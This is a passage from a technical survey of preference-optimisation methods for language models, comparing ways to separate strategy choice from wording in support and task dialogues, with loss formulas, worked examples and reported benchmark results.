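| Model | Best strategy picked: untrained | After Phase 1 | Problems solved: untrained | After Phase 1 | After both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 44% | 76% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
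| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 75% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 74% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 68% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |

The models became much better at picking a strategy but hardly better at solving problems until Phase 2. Training also raised DeepSeek-R1's score on one of the test sets from 61.0% to 65.8% even when the prompt gave it the best strategy, so that it had none to choose. Still, strategy seems to matter for some problems, since the two phases together added 10.4 points on the training problems where the strategies' scores were furthest apart and 6.2 points on the other training problems.

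The ablation removes only Phase 2, so it cannot show whether Phase 2 would have done as well without Phase 1. The strategy scores come from models that had finished only Phase 1. Phase 2 updates the same weights, so it could have changed which strategies the models choose again, as execution pairs may have done in Zhang and colleagues' joint models.

With DeepSeek-R1 on that test set, the full method scored 69.8% and ordinary DPO with right-or-wrong labels scored 65.3%. The full method also scored about three points higher on programming and causal reasoning. Both the labels and the pairs differed in these comparisons, so the results are stronger evidence for the full method than for the separation into phases.

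### Changing the instruction to fit the reply

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) change the prompt and keep both replies unchanged. They study conversations in which a system prompt sets several constraints, such as a word limit or a format. The chosen reply is usually the one that satisfies more constraints, but it may break one that the rejected reply satisfies, and DPO then trains the model against that constraint.

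Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. The chosen reply satisfies A, B, C and D, and the rejected reply satisfies D, E and F. The first reply is chosen because it satisfies more constraints, but training on the pair also discourages the model from following E and F. Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) replaces E and F in the prompt with their opposites. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen reply now satisfies all six constraints, and the rejected one satisfies only D.

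| Advantage of the chosen reply | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prompt with E and F reversed | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 5 |

The same two replies then form a second pair, with A, B and C reversed in the prompt. The previously rejected reply now satisfies every constraint and becomes the chosen one. Using both pairs also helps with attributes that no constraint mentions. Suppose the first reply is also more cheerful. It is chosen in one pair and rejected in the other, and the chosen reply has a constraint advantage of 5 both times. Cheerfulness then has a mean difference of zero and no correlation with the constraints, so neither mean bias nor leakage gives it any weight in the linear model.

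The loss is DPO's with one addition. If $m$ is the margin under the reversed prompt and $g$ is the number of constraints on which the replies differ, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m - \gamma g)\big], \qquad \beta = 0.1,\ \gamma = 0.05$$

A pair that differs on five constraints needs a margin 0.25 higher than an ordinary DPO pair to reach the same loss.

RPO produces pairs that differ in several respects, with all the differences favouring the same reply. We cannot tell from a single pair how the margin divides among A, B, C, E and F, but pairs that differ on other combinations of constraints can help.

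Huang and colleagues tested their method on dialogue. For training, GPT-4o-mini wrote conversations of up to five turns, playing both a user and an assistant with its own system prompt. The model to be trained generated five candidate replies per turn, and GPT-4o-mini checked each constraint separately. They evaluated the trained model on SysBench, which has 500 five-turn conversations with constraints in the system prompt, and Multi-IF, which has three-turn conversations. The scores below are averages out of 100.

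| Model | SysBench: DPO | SysBench: RPO | Multi-IF: DPO | Multi-IF: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

RPO did better in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. Some of the gain may come from more data, because RPO can use two replies with equal totals and uses each pair of replies twice. KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad, scored 68.8 on Multi-IF with the smaller Llama, almost as much as RPO. On SysBench it scored 63.3, well below RPO's 67.1.

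Reversing an instruction works well when a reply either satisfies or breaks it, but few instructions in support conversations are like that. Suppose a system prompt tells the supporter to answer the seeker's question and acknowledge their feelings. The curt self-disclosure (PsNr) satisfies the first instruction and breaks the second. RPO would change the second to "do not acknowledge their feelings", which makes the curt reply correct. Unless the model attends closely to the instruction, it may learn to be curt in general rather than only on request. Strategy is even harder to reverse, because "use self-disclosure" has no single opposite and the supporter could use any of seven other strategies instead.

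### Pairs that differ only in what doesn't matter

Another way to separate two attributes is to train the model on ties, which teach it to ignore one of them. A tie here is a pair of responses that differ only in something that doesn't matter, with the winner assigned at random. Training on ties comes from work on spurious correlations, and Moya and colleagues extend it in *Selective Tie Learning* by working out which ties to use.

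The two small datasets from the linear example, one with mean bias and one with leakage, show why ties work. Add $\rho$ ties for every preference pair, each with no difference in quality and a difference of 3 in length. Because the winner is random, the length differences of +3 and −3 cancel and add nothing to the total behind $\mu_2$. Because the quality difference is zero, they add nothing to $\Sigma_{12}$ either. They add only to $\Sigma_{22}$, so with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ still computed from the preference pairs, the weight on length becomes

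$$w_2 = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{11}\,\mu_2 - \Sigma_{12}\,\mu_1)}{\Sigma_{11}\,(\Sigma_{22}+9\rho)-\Sigma_{12}^2}$$

The numerator is the same as before and the denominator grows with every tie.

| Ties per preference pair | Weight on length, mean-bias dataset | Weight on length, leakage dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The weight on quality stays at 1.2 in the first dataset and falls from 1.33 to 1.2 in the second. Ties shrink the weight on length whether the model has learned to favour length or to penalise it, so a developer doesn't need to know which it has learned.

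The same holds without the small-margin approximation. Averaged over the two possible winners, the loss on a tie and its derivative with respect to the margin are

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

The derivative is zero only when the margin is zero. At a length weight of 0.4, the margin on one of these ties is 1.2 and the derivative is 0.27, so training lowers the weight.

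Training on a tie does nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two responses, which suggests choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins. Moya and colleagues derive this rule for linear models under an assumption about how the ties are distributed. The rule requires only a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. That model scores every candidate tie, and a fresh model then trains on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties together. They compared the margin rule with a more computationally intensive method that estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the irrelevant attribute. The margin rule did about as well in most of their experiments and better in one.

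They tested the rule on a small Llama model, using 5,000 preference pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, the better hotels had more appealing irrelevant details during training and less appealing ones in the test. The model's test accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 ties drawn at random, 92.1% with 500 chosen by the rule, and 95.3% with the whole pool. A model could do well on this test by learning to prefer hotels with less appealing irrelevant details, so they also tested on hotels whose irrelevant details were unrelated to which hotel was better. Accuracy there was 92.9% with the selected ties and 85.7% with the random ones.

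The other task used real answers to safety-related prompts, with blue diamond emojis inserted so that the safe answer usually had more of them. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 59.3% when the ties were chosen at random and 68.4% when those with the largest margins were chosen. Using the whole pool lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the emoji shortcut had been useful there.

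Neither task involved multi-turn dialogue, and both had an irrelevant attribute that the researchers could edit without changing anything else. In support conversations, length would be the obvious attribute to edit, since the chosen replies in DecoupledESC's data are longer on average. But it is hard to lengthen a reply without also making it warmer or more repetitive.

Ties are more appealing for equally suitable strategies, because a human label often rules out good alternatives. They could stop DPO from adding a new preference bias towards questions, but they would preserve any such bias the reference model already had. This is because a margin of zero means that the probabilities of both strategies have changed by the same factor relative to the reference model, not that the strategies are equally probable.

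### Pairs on which the objectives conflict

The hardest pairs to clean up are those like PsNr against NsPr, where one reply has the better strategy and the other has the better wording. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the share of such conflicts in the training data and found that they make it harder for a model to do well on several objectives. To address this, it has the model generate replacement responses that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. However, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning* (2026) finds that removing conflicting pairs can discard useful supervision.

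Both findings can hold because a conflicting pair is a good source of information even though it is a poor target for imitation. If a developer labels each attribute separately and trains one model on both labels with equal weight, the combined loss for the conflicting pair is exactly the tie loss above. Training pulls the margin towards zero, so the model learns no preference between a curt self-disclosure and a warm question. Nothing in the pair directs it towards a warm self-disclosure, which is better than either. With unequal weights, the margin settles at a nonzero value, but the pair still doesn't contain the better reply.

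A replacement supplies that reply. Once the model has produced the warm self-disclosure (PsPr), a developer can pair it with each of the original replies. The replies in one pair then differ only in wording and those in the other only in strategy, although training on the second pair still penalises a well-worded question.

Deleting conflicting pairs without replacing them, by contrast, removes the evidence they could provide about how much each attribute counts. In the earlier example with two attributes, agreeing pairs fixed only the sum of the weights. If only agreeing pairs remain, the trade-off between the attributes depends on which is easier to learn.

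The separate labels on a conflicting pair are also clear, since one reply has the better strategy and the other has the better wording. They interfere only when they are combined into a single unconditional preference. A model can learn from both labels if its input names the attribute being compared. RPO keeps conflicting pairs in a similar way, by using a reversed prompt that specifies the constraints the winning reply was meant to satisfy.

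Replacement also requires a person or model that can write a reply that is good in every respect. Huang and colleagues turned to reversal partly because a weak model may not produce such a reply in a limited number of attempts, and success becomes less likely as the number of constraints grows.

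## Naming or weighting attributes in the loss

A mixed pair can stay in the dataset if the loss uses more information about it than which output won. Researchers have added the name of the attribute the label refers to, a weight for each attribute, or a selection of the turns and words that should count. Mohsin and colleagues separate strategy from execution by training on each in its own phase. Adding the attribute's name to the input could make the same distinction in a single phase.

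### A tag for each attribute

*Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) presents a model that rewrites questions so that a search engine can use them. If a user who has been discussing the singer Cat Power asks when "the song" came out, the rewrite has to name the singer and the song. A rewrite can be judged by whether it makes sense without the conversation, whether it finds relevant passages, and whether it leads to a good answer. These qualities can conflict, since the words added to make a question self-contained may make the search less accurate.

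Cao and colleagues need a label for each quality but no human annotators. A language model writes several candidate rewrites, retrieves 100 passages with each and answers each. A candidate scores well on rewriting if its meaning is close to that of the other candidates, with a bonus for length. It scores well on retrieval if its passages overlap with theirs, and on response if its answer resembles theirs. For each quality, the candidates with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and a tag in front of the prompt names the quality. With $t$ for the tag, the loss is

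$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tag}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w\mid t,x) - g(y_l\mid t,x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but the longer prompt lets one pair of outputs have opposite labels without contradiction. Without tags, opposite labels on the same two rewrites act as a tie and pull their margin to zero. With tags, the pair has two margins, computed from different conditional probabilities, so one can be positive while the other is negative. Such disagreements are common here. On TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations that change topic, the rankings by rewriting and by retrieval had a Kendall's tau of 0.36, so they order nearly a third of candidate pairs differently.

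In the support conversation, the curt self-disclosure (PsNr) would be preferred to the warm question (NsPr) under a strategy tag, and the preference would reverse under a wording tag. The response term stays in the margin under a strategy tag, so this pair alone would train the model to word self-disclosures curtly under that tag, and other pairs have to correct this.

The linear model from earlier shows how they can. Suppose each tag has its own weights, agreeing pairs differ by (1, 1) in strategy and wording, and conflicting pairs differ by (1, −1) when the output with the better strategy is chosen. Under the strategy tag, only weights of (2, 0) give both kinds of pair a margin of 2, the target of the small-margin fit. Under the wording tag, the same reasoning gives (0, 2). Without the conflicting pairs, the only difference under either tag would be (1, 1), so the conflicting pairs make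 the tags learnable.

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) also argues that conflicts are especially informative. Its training data present each scenario under two opposing stated preferences, with a suitable output for each. A supervised loss trains the model to imitate both outputs without comparing them.

Cao and colleagues tested the tags by removing them from training. The full system writes one query under each tag and joins the three into a single search. The versions without tags instead join three samples from the same prompt. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, shown here out of 100.

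| Version, on TopiOCQA | Mean reciprocal rank | Relevant passages found in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with tags, three queries joined | 41.4 | 77.4% |
| DPO without tags, three samples joined | 39.2 | 74.3% |
| No DPO, three samples joined | 29.1 | 65.8% |
| DPO with tags, rewriting query only | 38.1 | 74.7% |
| DPO with tags, response query only | 37.7 | 73.9% |
| DPO with tags, retrieval query only | 37.3 | 73.5% |

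Of the 12.3-point gain in mean reciprocal rank, 10.1 points came from preference training without tags and 2.2 from the tags. The tags may have helped by making the queries more varied rather than by resolving conflicts, because three different queries together find more than three similar ones. A fairer test would compare a single tagged query with a single untagged one. Oddly, the query written under the retrieval tag was the worst at retrieval. Cao and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant content in the passages used for scoring.

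The tags changed what the model wrote. Queries were longest under the rewriting tag and shorter under the retrieval tag. But a supporter can't join three replies into one the way a search system joins queries, and a strategy tag or a wording tag alone doesn't tell the model to write a reply that is good in both strategy and wording.

### A label for every attribute at once

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, put all the attribute labels into one condition. Their experiments concern image generation, not dialogue, but they include a direct test of training on conflicting pairs. For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, a vector $\gamma$ records whether $y_1$ wins (+1), loses (−1) or ties (0) on each attribute. The loss uses each pair twice, the second time with the vector reversed:

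$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_1\mid x,\gamma)-g(y_2\mid x,\gamma)]\big) + \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_2\mid x,-\gamma)-g(y_1\mid x,-\gamma)]\big)\Big]$$

The reference model does not receive the vector $\gamma$. Swapping the two outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so the overall human preference affects the loss only as one more entry in $\gamma$. After training, the user sets every entry to "win".

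If $y_1$ is the curt self-disclosure and $y_2$ the warm question, $\gamma$ is (+1, −1), with +1 for strategy and −1 for wording. Training makes the self-disclosure more likely under that vector and the question more likely under (−1, +1). The developer would then ask for (+1, +1), hoping that the model has learned what each entry means and can combine them.

Jang and colleagues tested this on pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices. Four automatic scorers labelled each pair, one for aesthetic quality, one for match to the text and two for overall quality. The human choice was the fifth label. The win rates below are against Stable Diffusion 1.5 without this training, averaged over six automatic metrics.

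| Training | Pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | 66.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | Conflicting only | 59.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | Conflict-free only | 78.7% |
| Conditioned, human label only | Random | 73.5% |
| Conditioned, all five labels | Random | 81.1% |
| Conditioned, all five labels | Conflicting only | 77.0% |

Ordinary DPO did worse when trained on conflicting pairs than on random pairs, though it still beat the untrained model. The conditioned model learned much more from conflicting pairs. Four of the six metrics had also supplied training labels, but the advantage holds on the other two, where the conditioned model had win rates of 74.0% and 74.3%, compared with 56.6% and 61.9% for ordinary DPO.

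The vector accounts for only part of the gain. The conditioned model has extra network modules and a supervised stage before DPO, and that stage alone reached 75.4% on the same test prompts. With random pairs, the conditioned design scored 73.5% when it had only the human label, so about half of its 14.4-point lead over ordinary DPO required no additional labels. Filtering out conflicts also came within 2.4 points of the full method, but discarded 82% of the data.

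As further evidence of harm, Jang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO's implied reward agreed with the aesthetic label on only 35% of pairs where the human and aesthetic labels conflicted. But a model that had learned the human preference perfectly would score 0% on those pairs, so a low score shows that the model follows the human label. It doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the ability to produce attractive images.

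Even with the vector added, an easy attribute can enlarge the shared margin and so shrink the gradient on the others. When Jang and colleagues trained with every entry present, the aesthetic win rate reached 96.0%, but the win rate for matching the text fell to 49.2%, slightly worse than the untrained model. Randomly setting entries to "tie" during training changed these rates to 91.8% and 57.6%. A supporter model trained on strategy and wording vectors would probably need a similar adjustment.

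Dialogue with two attributes could also be harder because conflicting pairs never include a win on both strategy and wording, so the developer would be asking for a combination that training had not covered. With five labels, a conflicting pair can still have several wins, which gives the model many partial combinations to learn from. Adding PsPr–NsNr pairs would supply the missing combination in the two-attribute case.

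### Mixing several rankings

A developer may instead decide in advance how much each attribute should count. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that a single ranking cannot represent judgements on several attributes. If one reply is better on strategy and another on wording, a single score cannot preserve both orderings, so reducing the judgements to one comparison discards information about the trade-off.

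Their method, λ-DPO, uses a list of candidates instead of a pair. For each attribute $k$, a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ divides a probability of 1 among the candidates according to their scores on that attribute. A vector of weights $\lambda$, which sum to 1, mixes these targets, and training brings the model's relative probabilities close to the mixture:

$$p^{\lambda}(y_i) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,p^{(k)}(y_i), \qquad P_\theta(y_i) = \frac{e^{\beta g(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta g(y_j)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p^{\lambda}(y_i)\log P_\theta(y_i)\Big]$$

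It needs a score for every candidate on every attribute. Sun and colleagues took these scores from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has several responses with separate ratings.

For the support conversation, suppose that the strategy target gives 0.4 to each self-disclosure and 0.1 to each question, and that the wording target gives 0.4 to each well-worded reply and 0.1 to each badly worded one. The mixtures are then

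| Candidate | Equal weights | 70% strategy, 30% wording |
|---|---|---|
| Warm self-disclosure (PsPr) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Curt self-disclosure (PsNr) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Warm question (NsPr) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stock question (NsNr) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The weights determine whether the curt self-disclosure should rank above the warm question, so their order no longer depends on which attribute is easier for the model to learn. The warm self-disclosure ranks first either way. This is better than one unexplained label if the developer knows the right weights.

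Even this list does not fully determine the choice of strategy. A model can raise the probability of both self-disclosures by choosing self-disclosure more often. It can also choose self-disclosure equally often but make these two wordings more likely when it does. Either change, or any mixture of them, can produce the same $P_\theta$ because the strategy and response terms still enter only as a sum.

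Nor does mixing escape the argument about single scores. The model's gain $g(y)$ is one number for each output, so a trained model has one ranking of the candidates. Sun and colleagues propose drawing $\lambda$ at random during training, so that one model learns a range of trade-offs and users can later choose among them. But the model never receives $\lambda$ as an input, and the loss is linear in it. Averaging over uniformly drawn weights for $m$ attributes gives

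$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}^{(k)}\Big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ is the loss for attribute $k$ alone. This is the loss for equal weights, apart from random variation between updates. Changing $\lambda$ after training has nothing to act on, so the control that Sun and colleagues claim doesn't follow from their formulas. Putting the weights in the prompt could provide it, much as a tag does. A supporter that only has to send one reply may not need such control, because one sensible ranking is enough to choose that reply.

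λ-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on average over six general benchmarks for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. None of the benchmarks involved staged dialogue. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose from 43.69 for DPO to 46.23 for λ-DPO with equal weights. Training on one attribute at a time gave 45.53 to 45.78, so most of the gain seems to come from the lists of candidates or their detailed scores and little from mixing attributes.

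Sun and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict how well each set of weights would perform, then sampled weights with a probability that rises exponentially with the predicted score. This raised the average score to 46.82. The ten weightings in their published example average about 20%, 23%, 32% and 25%, so by the same linear argument the schedule is close to a fixed weighting that slightly favours instruction-following. They didn't test that fixed weighting.

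### Choosing which turns count

Other methods apply the preference label to a smaller part of the output. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations, where comparing whole dialogues may penalise many harmless turns along with one mistake. Its agents play roles in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where each character has a private goal, for example in a negotiation.

When a conversation scores below 7 out of 10 on the agent's goal, GPT-4o identifies a turn that mattered and could have been better. The agent restarts from that point five times, and the best continuation becomes the positive example if it improves on the original. GPT-4o then selects the stretch of turns that explains the improvement, and the method takes a stretch of equal length from the original. The extra labels are thus a location for the mistake and the length of the segment. If a segment runs from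 turn $e$ to turn $e+k$, the loss adds up the ordinary margins $m_t$ of its turns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k} m_t\Big)\Big]$$

The chosen and rejected segments must have the same number of turns because the derivation adds the same unknown constant for every turn, and the constants cancel only when both sides have equally many. In practice, training collapsed when the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one, and also when the rejected segment had five and the chosen one had three.

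On SOTOPIA, a Llama-3.1-8B agent talking to a copy of itself had a goal score of 7.95 after DPO on single turns, 8.29 after training on whole sessions and 8.56 after SDPO. Fixing the segment length at three turns gave 8.40, and five turns gave 8.34, so choosing the segment helps a little more than using a fixed number of turns. These figures come from one test run. The authors checked 40 pairs and judged about two thirds of GPT-4o's decisions clearly correct and most of the rest ambiguous.

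SDPO suits mistakes whose effects appear later. Suppose the supporter asks a question instead of saying what keeps them motivated, and the seeker withdraws over the next few messages. A segment that starts at that question excludes the harmless encouragement before it from the loss. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected segment can still contain turns without errors, and every supporter word in the segment counts toward the loss. For a one-turn segment, the loss is exactly the DPO loss, with the strategy and response terms still added together. A three-turn segment adds up three of each.

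### Choosing which words count

*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) weights individual tokens. It defines "ambiguous content" as tokens that are identical or similar in both outputs. This differs from ambiguity about whether an output won because of its strategy or its wording. The reason can be unclear even when two replies share no words, and it can be obvious when they are nearly identical.

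Li and colleagues argue that DPO raises a shared token's probability in the chosen output and lowers it in the rejected one, so the updates may interfere. Their method, AAO, needs no extra labels. It compares each token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents it, with those of the other output's tokens. The result is a similarity score $S$ between 0 and 1. A small network sets the thresholds $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$, that determine each token's weight:

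$$w = \begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S>a\\ 1 & \text{if } b\le S\le a\\ 1+S & \text{if } S<b\end{cases}$$

An identical token has a score of 1 and so no weight, while a token with a score of 0.9, which is above the upper threshold, has a weight of 0.01. Distinctive tokens are supposed to receive extra weight, but a token with a similarity of zero has a weight of 1, the same as a token in the middle range. The published scoring formula also seems to contain a mistake. It scales each token's similarities by that token's own range and then takes the largest, which would give every token a score of 1. The accompanying text describes normalising across all the tokens, which makes more sense.

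When training started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, AAO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction-following, from DPO's 26.0% to 41.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, it raised the win rate from 31.3% to 40.2%, or from 22.5% to 28.4% after correcting for length. Random token weights did no better than DPO on Arena-Hard, at 25.4%, so the choice of weights matters. The training also includes a loss that favours a high probability for the chosen output, which could explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues say their account of shared tokens needs more rigorous analysis.

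The warm self-disclosure and the stock question from the support conversation show how the two methods differ. The table covers the case where SDPO has selected this turn and only repeated or closely related words pass AAO's upper threshold.

| Tokens | What they do | Weight in SDPO | Weight in AAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The markers for self-disclosure and question | Name the strategy | 1 | 1 or more |
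| "I" in both replies | Opens a disclosure in one and a stock phrase in the other | 1 | 0 |
| "feels" and "feel" | Describe the supporter's day in one and the seeker's state in the other | 1 | Close to 0 |
| "weeks", "breakfast" | Disclose something personal and convey sympathy | 1 | 1 or more |
| "Why", "can't" | Ask a question and sound reproachful | 1 | 1 or more |

SDPO treats all these tokens alike. AAO removes the "I" that begins the disclosure because the other reply also contains "I", although the word has a different function there. The tokens it keeps still mix strategy with wording. If two replies share a strategy, AAO gives the marker no weight, but the marker's contribution already cancels in ordinary DPO.

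If the output begins with an explicit strategy marker, token weights could isolate the strategy by giving the marker a weight of 1 and the reply's words a weight of 0. With PsPr against NsPr, this would favour self-disclosure without penalising the wording of the warm question, much as DecoupledESC's planner pairs do. The developer would first have to know that the pair should teach strategy, and can't infer this from word similarity or a turn's position. Without a marker, only the words of the reply express the strategy. For example, "I've had weeks like that too" is both a self-disclosure and an expression of sympathy, so a higher weight on those words strengthens both.

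## Replacing pairs with separate rewards

The remedies so far all train on comparisons between outputs, even when they add information to the label. Some researchers think comparisons are the wrong signal. A fixed pair covers only two of the many turns a model could produce, and it may correct mistakes the model no longer makes. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, also object that static preferences leave out whether the conversation achieved its purpose. The alternative is to let the model generate its own outputs, score each stage separately, and train on the scores.

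### From comparisons to scores

Policy-gradient training does this directly. The model samples an output, a rule or a judge scores it, and training changes the output's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds a baseline. A negative advantage makes the output less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established method of this kind, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need that network, as Liu, Dong and colleagues note in *GDPO* (2026), because it samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same context and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

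$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the output's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move far from the sampling model in one step. Most versions also penalise drift from a reference model, as DPO does through $\beta$.

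Suppose a model generates each of the four outputs from the motivation example once, and each output gets one reward of 1 or 0 for its strategy and another for its wording.

| Sampled output | Strategy reward | Wording reward | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from strategy alone | Advantage from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm self-disclosure (PsPr) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt self-disclosure (PsNr) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
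| Warm question (NsPr) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stock question (NsNr) | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

Even the summed reward gives the correct training signal for both decisions here. The self-disclosures have a higher average advantage than the questions, and within each strategy the warm wording has a higher advantage than the other wording. The model's own samples include the combinations of strategy and wording that a dataset of pairs usually lacks.

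The group has to contain those combinations, though. If the model generates only the curt self-disclosure and the warm question, both sums are 1, both advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing. Separate rewards still work in this case if each applies only to its own part of the output. The self-disclosure marker then becomes more likely and its curt words less likely, while the question marker becomes less likely and its warm words more likely. Joint DPO can't make both corrections from that pair. But as with separate DPO, scoring a strategy in isolation ignores how well the model can carry it out.

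### A planner and a response agent in customer service

Xu and colleagues propose Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization (GOPO), a system for online shopping support. Despite its name, it uses policy gradients and trains on no preference pairs. For each turn, a planner called the Expert Agent picks a sequence of up to five skills, and a Customer Service Agent writes a reply that has to follow them.

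The planner's reward measures how closely its sequence $P$ matches a reference sequence $T$ that a teacher generated in advance. Position matters in both lists. In a teacher's list of $n$ skills, the first has relevance $n$, the last has relevance 1, and skills outside the list have relevance 0. The reward is a ratio of discounted sums:

$$R^E = \frac{D(P)}{D(T)}, \qquad D(P) = \sum_{i}\frac{2^{\text{rel}(p_i)}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

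Suppose the teacher's list is to apologise, check the order and offer a refund. A planner that produces the same list earns 1. Swapping the first two skills earns 0.84, and offering a refund without the other two earns 0.11. A pair of strategies could only label each of the last two plans as rejected, while this reward also measures how close each plan is to the teacher's list.

The formula also doesn't penalise irrelevant skills added at the end of a list, and apologising three times would score 1.59, more than the teacher's own list. The planner would therefore need a separate rule against repeating skills.

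For the response agent, GPT-4 scores each reply on several dimensions, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the reward $R^A$. The agent's loss also penalises replies whose meaning is far from the chosen skills. A joint reward then combines the two agents' results at turn $t$:

$$R_t = w_t^E R_t^E + w_t^A R_t^A$$

The planner's weight $w_t^E$ rises over the conversation, so the reward emphasizes good replies early on and progress towards a business goal later. With illustrative weights of 0.3 for the plan and 0.7 for the reply, a turn that scores 0.9 on planning and 0.5 on wording gets a reward of 0.62. Late in the conversation, with the weights reversed, the same turn gets 0.78.

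Xu and colleagues present this as training for business value, but the rewards they define are proxies for it. They reward the planner for agreeing with a teacher, much as DecoupledESC trains its planner to match human labels, and they reward the response agent for responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

The task score used to evaluate the system credits a conversation for matching the customer's needs, delivering information and guiding the customer onwards, and gives less credit when these take more turns. All the models below started from Qwen-7B-Chat.

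| Training | Mgshop | MultiWOZ | TmallBrand-A | TmallBrand-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7454 | 0.6127 | 0.6791 | 0.6685 |
| Supervised | 0.8363 | 0.7015 | 0.7689 | 0.7592 |
| PPO | 0.8584 | 0.7496 | 0.8040 | 0.8126 |
| GOPO | 0.9243 | 0.7543 | 0.8393 | 0.8417 |

Of the four datasets, GOPO's largest gain over PPO is on Mgshop, where it scores 0.9243 against 0.8584. On MultiWOZ, the only widely used public benchmark of the four, the gain is under 0.005. The only other baseline was Memento, an agent method. Xu and colleagues did not run DPO, either joint or separate, so their results cannot show that rewards work better than preference pairs. PPO also trains on rewards, and GOPO differs from it both in its rewards and in using two agents.

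In ablations on a larger 14-billion-parameter model, removing the planner lowered the task score much less after training than before. Before training, the score fell from 0.7353 to 0.4327 on Mgshop and from 0.6371 to 0.1818 on TmallBrand-A. After training, it fell from 0.9475 to 0.9371 and from 0.8511 to 0.8023. The trained response agent could therefore do most of what the planner had contributed at the start.

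On Mgshop, replacing the planner with a larger general model gave worse results than having no planner, with scores ranging from 0.7384 to 0.8714. On TmallBrand-A, the replacements did better than no planner but worse than the original. Replacing the response agent usually lowered scores much less. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two agents work well because they were trained together. That seems plausible, though the general models had also never learned the teacher's preferred sequences.

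### Fixing the plan before training the reply

*EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies separate training signals to emotional support. Before each reply, the model writes a short trace containing the seeker's state, the support strategy and the supporter's emotional tone. The trace stays in the history, so at the next turn the model has a record of its earlier decisions as well as the conversation.

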